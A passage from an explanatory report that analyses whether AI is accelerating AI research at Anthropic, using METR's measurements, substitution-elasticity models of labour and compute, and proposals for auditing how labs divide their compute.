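The two statements are compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be supplying most of the extra effort that keeps progress steady, which would make it a major factor in the gains even though the trend is a straight line. The lab's progress may also have sped up after it prepared the October report. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, though, and the head of a company's AI lab has reasons to present its progress as fast.

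### A step up or a loop that compounds

An intelligence explosion requires research to keep getting faster, not just to speed up once. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If AI has given research a one-time speedup, the index will keep rising by 19 points a year, for a total of 57 points over three years. If the pace multiplies by 1.9 every year, the index will rise by 19, 36 and 69 points, for a total of 124. The first year's data can't distinguish the two cases because the gain is 19 points in both.

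METR's figure of 1.9 compares one period with another, so it cannot distinguish between these cases. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more likely than a one-time jump in scores. METR would have to compare several periods after October 2025 to find out whether the pace is still rising, and one year of noisy scores provides little data for that.

Some evidence suggests that AI's contribution is growing. METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration was larger in October 2026 than in late 2025. Cotra's argument about easy ideas also implies that AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

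But AI's contribution could also have grown because people were still learning to use it. The share of code that Claude writes rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about fifteen months, and it can't rise above 100%. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. These are increases of 130% and then about 40%, although Kwa thinks the second-quarter figure may cover only the first half of that quarter. Once everyone uses the tools for everything, further gains can come only from better models.

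METR also did not estimate r, which has to be above 1 for the loop to compound in the labour model. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which leads to superintelligence within a year, assumes that the acceleration compounds.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off because research judgment does not improve with more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, people still set the direction while the efficiency gains compound. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on how much computing power they have and how quickly they find more efficient methods. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks it is probably heading into the second. It argues that most progress comes from small steps, such as scaling something up and fixing what breaks, and that Claude is already good at these.

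The bottlenecks Anthropic reports are a reason for some caution about the second scenario. Besides the backlog in code review, its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. If people have to choose among them, more ideas will not help much until AI can also choose well.

### How much of this is agents designing agents

Very little of the measured speed-up comes from AI systems that design a whole successor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

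For now, AI mostly lets people try more of their own ideas. One researcher told METR that they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. A member of Anthropic's staff said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

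Claude designs parts of its successors in a limited sense, since it writes much of the code used to build them. But a person usually decides what that code should do, and the company combines the parts into a new model. This arrangement is closer to the research workforce that Eth and Davidson describe than to Good's machine that designs a better machine. If METR's central estimate is right, a company can roughly double its pace of progress without any agent designing a complete successor.

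## Whether computing power for experiments limits the gain

An AI system that proposes a new training method has to test it by training models, which requires chips. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no extra chips, many of them might have to wait to run their experiments. This is a case of Thorstad's point that one slow step can hold up a whole process. The equation behind the returns parameter, r, leaves out this limit because labour is its only research input.

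### What a hundredfold rise in labour buys

Suppose every experiment needs one researcher and one chip for a day. A hundred researchers sharing one chip can then run no more experiments than one researcher. At the other extreme, researchers might learn as much by thinking as by testing, so labour could fully replace chips. Real research is somewhere in between, since a larger staff can at least plan each experiment more carefully.

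Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A standard formula for the research effort F that a company gets from research compute K and labour L is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. The table shows how many times research effort rises when labour grows and compute does not, if the two start with equal weight.

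| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (labour replaces compute well) | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (each is useless without the other) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, there is a limit to what more labour can achieve with fixed compute, but that limit can be very high. With σ at 0.9, a hundredfold rise in labour achieves almost as much as it would with σ at 1, and the limit matters only after labour has grown much further.

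Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation based on Jones's work and worked out when software progress would run away on a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ has to be above 1, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is 1, φ + (1−γ)λ has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, φ alone has to be above 1.

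The values φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 gave an r of 1.2 in the labour model. With these values, if σ is above 1, the sum is 1.1 and progress explodes. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require each discovery to make the next percentage gain easier to find. If that were true, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

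These are conditions for growth that never stops accelerating. A company with σ at 0.9 would not meet them but could still increase its research effort several hundredfold.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from how much computing four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) bought per employee as wages and computing prices changed between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more computing per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same ratio. If computing per employee rises fourfold, σ is 2.

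Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more computing per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes.

But models also grew. An experiment that was informative about a small model in 2016 may not be very informative about a huge one in 2024, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford instead of how much computing it has. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

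They repeated both estimates with changes to the data or method:

| Data or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjustment using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

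In the raw-compute version, calculating compute prices differently moves σ from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is too generous to this version.

The near-frontier version has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though it is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. On the other hand, accounting for model size changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right thing to count.

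Both versions also rest on 27 yearly observations from a period when computing per employee was rising. An intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips would instead keep increasing the amount of labour per chip, a situation no company has yet been in.

Later models are more detailed but do not settle the value of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models as separate uses of computing power, any of which could become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model limits on experiments, so its conditions for an explosion assume that experiments are not a bottleneck.

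### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers could run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier on the number of experiments, but a fixed multiplier does not change their conditions for an explosion. It raises both the starting level and the limit on what added labour can achieve, but the limit remains. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to find ways to learn from ever smaller tests.

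Some discoveries may not show up in small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. A researcher who tested such a change on a small model could wrongly discard it. The piece also suggests that better data may account for most software progress. Because it describes existing estimates of software progress as extremely uncertain, it gives a reason to doubt small experiments but doesn't prove them inadequate.

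There is more direct evidence for gains from choosing experiments better. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power that the best human expert needed to reach the same score. That gain came from skill alone, but the tasks were small and used a single chip.

AI can also write more efficient code. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. Larger efficiency gains would help less than they seem to if researchers need experiments close to the scale of the most advanced models. Suppose a company's research chips can run one full-size experiment at a time, and new code doubles the efficiency of all training. The company can then run two experiments of the old size. But it will probably also use the new code to train a more capable model, and an experiment at that model's scale will again take up all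 the research chips.

### How much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be

These formulas can be applied to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. From this, Cotra inferred that algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before, and that researchers must therefore be 4 to 9 times as fast. The second step assumes that σ is 1 and that labour and research compute have equal weight. Cotra's final figure is about 10 because it allows for easy ideas running out sooner, which hiring at the old rate cannot offset.

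A tenfold speed-up here means that everyone at Anthropic would do everything ten times faster, including reading and thinking. This is a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a speed-up by hiring any number of people, because members of large teams get in each other's way.

The 4-to-9 step depends heavily on σ. Researchers would have to be only 3.2 to 5.8 times as fast if σ is 2.58, but 5.4 to 26 times as fast if it is 0.7. If σ is 0.5, no speed-up of labour could quite double algorithmic progress unless research compute also grew faster. So if Cotra's figure for algorithms is right, either labour can replace compute to a fair degree or Anthropic has given its researchers a lot more compute.

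Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. Whether it can compound with a limited supply of chips again depends on σ. A second tenfold rise in labour takes research effort from 3.2 to 10 times its original level if σ is 1, but barely raises it, from 1.8 to 1.98 times, if σ is 0.5.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR looked for bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration and found none, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether METR expected labour to replace chips or Anthropic to obtain more of them.

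### Tadepalli's case for crediting the chips

Karthik Tadepalli thinks the second explanation is likely. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but research compute is separate. In a post of 28 November 2026, he argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionately more computing power for experiments.

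He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive. If research compute stays on its old path, progress rises 1.66-fold. If compute also rises 2.5-fold, that multiplies progress by a further 1.51, for a total increase of 2.5-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of that joint gain and compute 45%. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, uses this split to attribute about 44 of those 80 percentage points to AI and 36 to compute. The other 20% of the acceleration is unexplained.

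Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's research compute. He infers the increase from what a sensible company would do, and he admits that the inference depends on several assumptions:

- **The price of extra computing stays constant.** He thinks this is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and customers. But for AI to deserve 80% of the joint gain, each doubling of research compute would have to make further computing about 2.5 times as expensive. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when each doubling makes computing four times as expensive, because the company then needs the chips too badly to do without them.
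- **Anthropic can move its computing quickly.** For AI to deserve 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading companies were not constantly reconsidering how to divide their chips.
- **The weights are roughly right.** A split of 90 for labour and 10 for compute would favour METR's view. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because Epoch AI's estimates show companies spending less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input according to what it contributes, labour's weight should be below 55, which would reduce AI's share further.

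Some of METR's interviews fit his account. One researcher described the staff as "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" now that code no longer slows them down, which is what we would expect if they had more experiments ready than chips to run them on.

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes compute used to serve customers, whose demand also grew enormously, and steady fourfold growth each year would not explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's argument holds only if research compute has grown faster since AI began to help than it did before.

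Part of the disagreement with METR is about which gains count as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the whole gain. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. His own division of the gain is more useful for judging a software-only explosion, which assumes that the stock of chips is fixed. In the example above, fixed chips would reduce the gain from 2.5-fold to 1.66-fold. Because limiting chips reduces the gain, he thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

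### What the eightfold rise in code adds

If research compute kept up with labour, progress in algorithms would rise one for one with labour. Anthropic's researchers would then need a speed-up of only 2 to 3 times at first, before easy ideas started to run out, which is much less than Cotra infers. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, based on the eightfold rise in code per person, falls within that range. Tadepalli's account therefore removes much of the apparent conflict between the code figures and METR's measurement.

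Kwa applies the same substitution formula to a researcher's working day, with coding and other work as the two inputs. The eightfold rise in code rules out the most pessimistic version of the formula, in which researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they used to spend half their time coding, even instantaneous coding would only let them double their other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. With σ at 0.3, Kwa calculates that an eightfold rise would require them to code about 114 times as fast while spending 3.5% of their time on it, which he considers implausibly little. He concludes that σ between coding and other work is probably at least 0.5.

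This does not transfer to labour and chips, which may be harder to substitute for each other. It also assumes that researchers divide their time to maximise research progress, but Kwa admits that people may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

His figures also show how much computing matters. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to make researchers 3.52 times as fast to double the pace of research by itself. If it did so within two years while research compute grew eightfold, the combined research input would rise 5.1-fold, but a company that counted only AI's contribution would report a doubling. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's simplest estimate of researcher speed would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

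A more direct measurement of researcher speed may soon be possible. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same goal, nobody could inflate the result with extra code of little value. But the pilot compared two AI models, so it leaves out whatever speed-up Opus 4.6 already gave over working without AI, and it did not test what happens when chips are scarce.

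### Observations that would separate the accounts

The simplest missing fact is how much research compute Anthropic used before and after October 2025. If Tadepalli is right and researchers became 2.5 times as fast, research compute should now be about 2.5 times what its earlier trend predicted. If compute stayed on trend while algorithmic progress still doubled or tripled, the gain came from labour alone, and Cotra's much larger speed-up of researchers becomes more likely.

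Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The test also needs earlier figures, because a snapshot cannot show a change in trend. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish audited totals, for example every two weeks. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, and think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. An error that small would easily allow a 2.5-fold increase to be detected.

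Such records would show whether compute rose, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. To learn that, researchers have to vary labour and compute separately. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and METR's pilot would only need to add a group of participants with far fewer chips. If σ is 1, a better AI model should bring the same percentage gain whatever the supply of chips. If σ is below 1, the gain should shrink when chips are scarce, and if σ is above 1, it should grow. Results from a small task might not hold for experiments near the size of the latest models. Companies could check this by counting in their own records how many improvements found in small tests also worked in full-size training.

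A company that deliberately cut its research compute would provide a full-scale but surprisingly weak test. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. With equal weights and unchanged labour, research effort would fall to 61% of its old level if σ is 2.58, 55% if σ is 1, and 47% if σ is 0.5. These results are too close for noisy measures of progress to distinguish reliably. A hundredfold rise in labour on fixed chips would distinguish them easily, since research effort would rise 35-fold if σ is 2.58 and less than twofold if σ is 0.5, but a company whose researchers became that productive would have a strong incentive to buy more chips.
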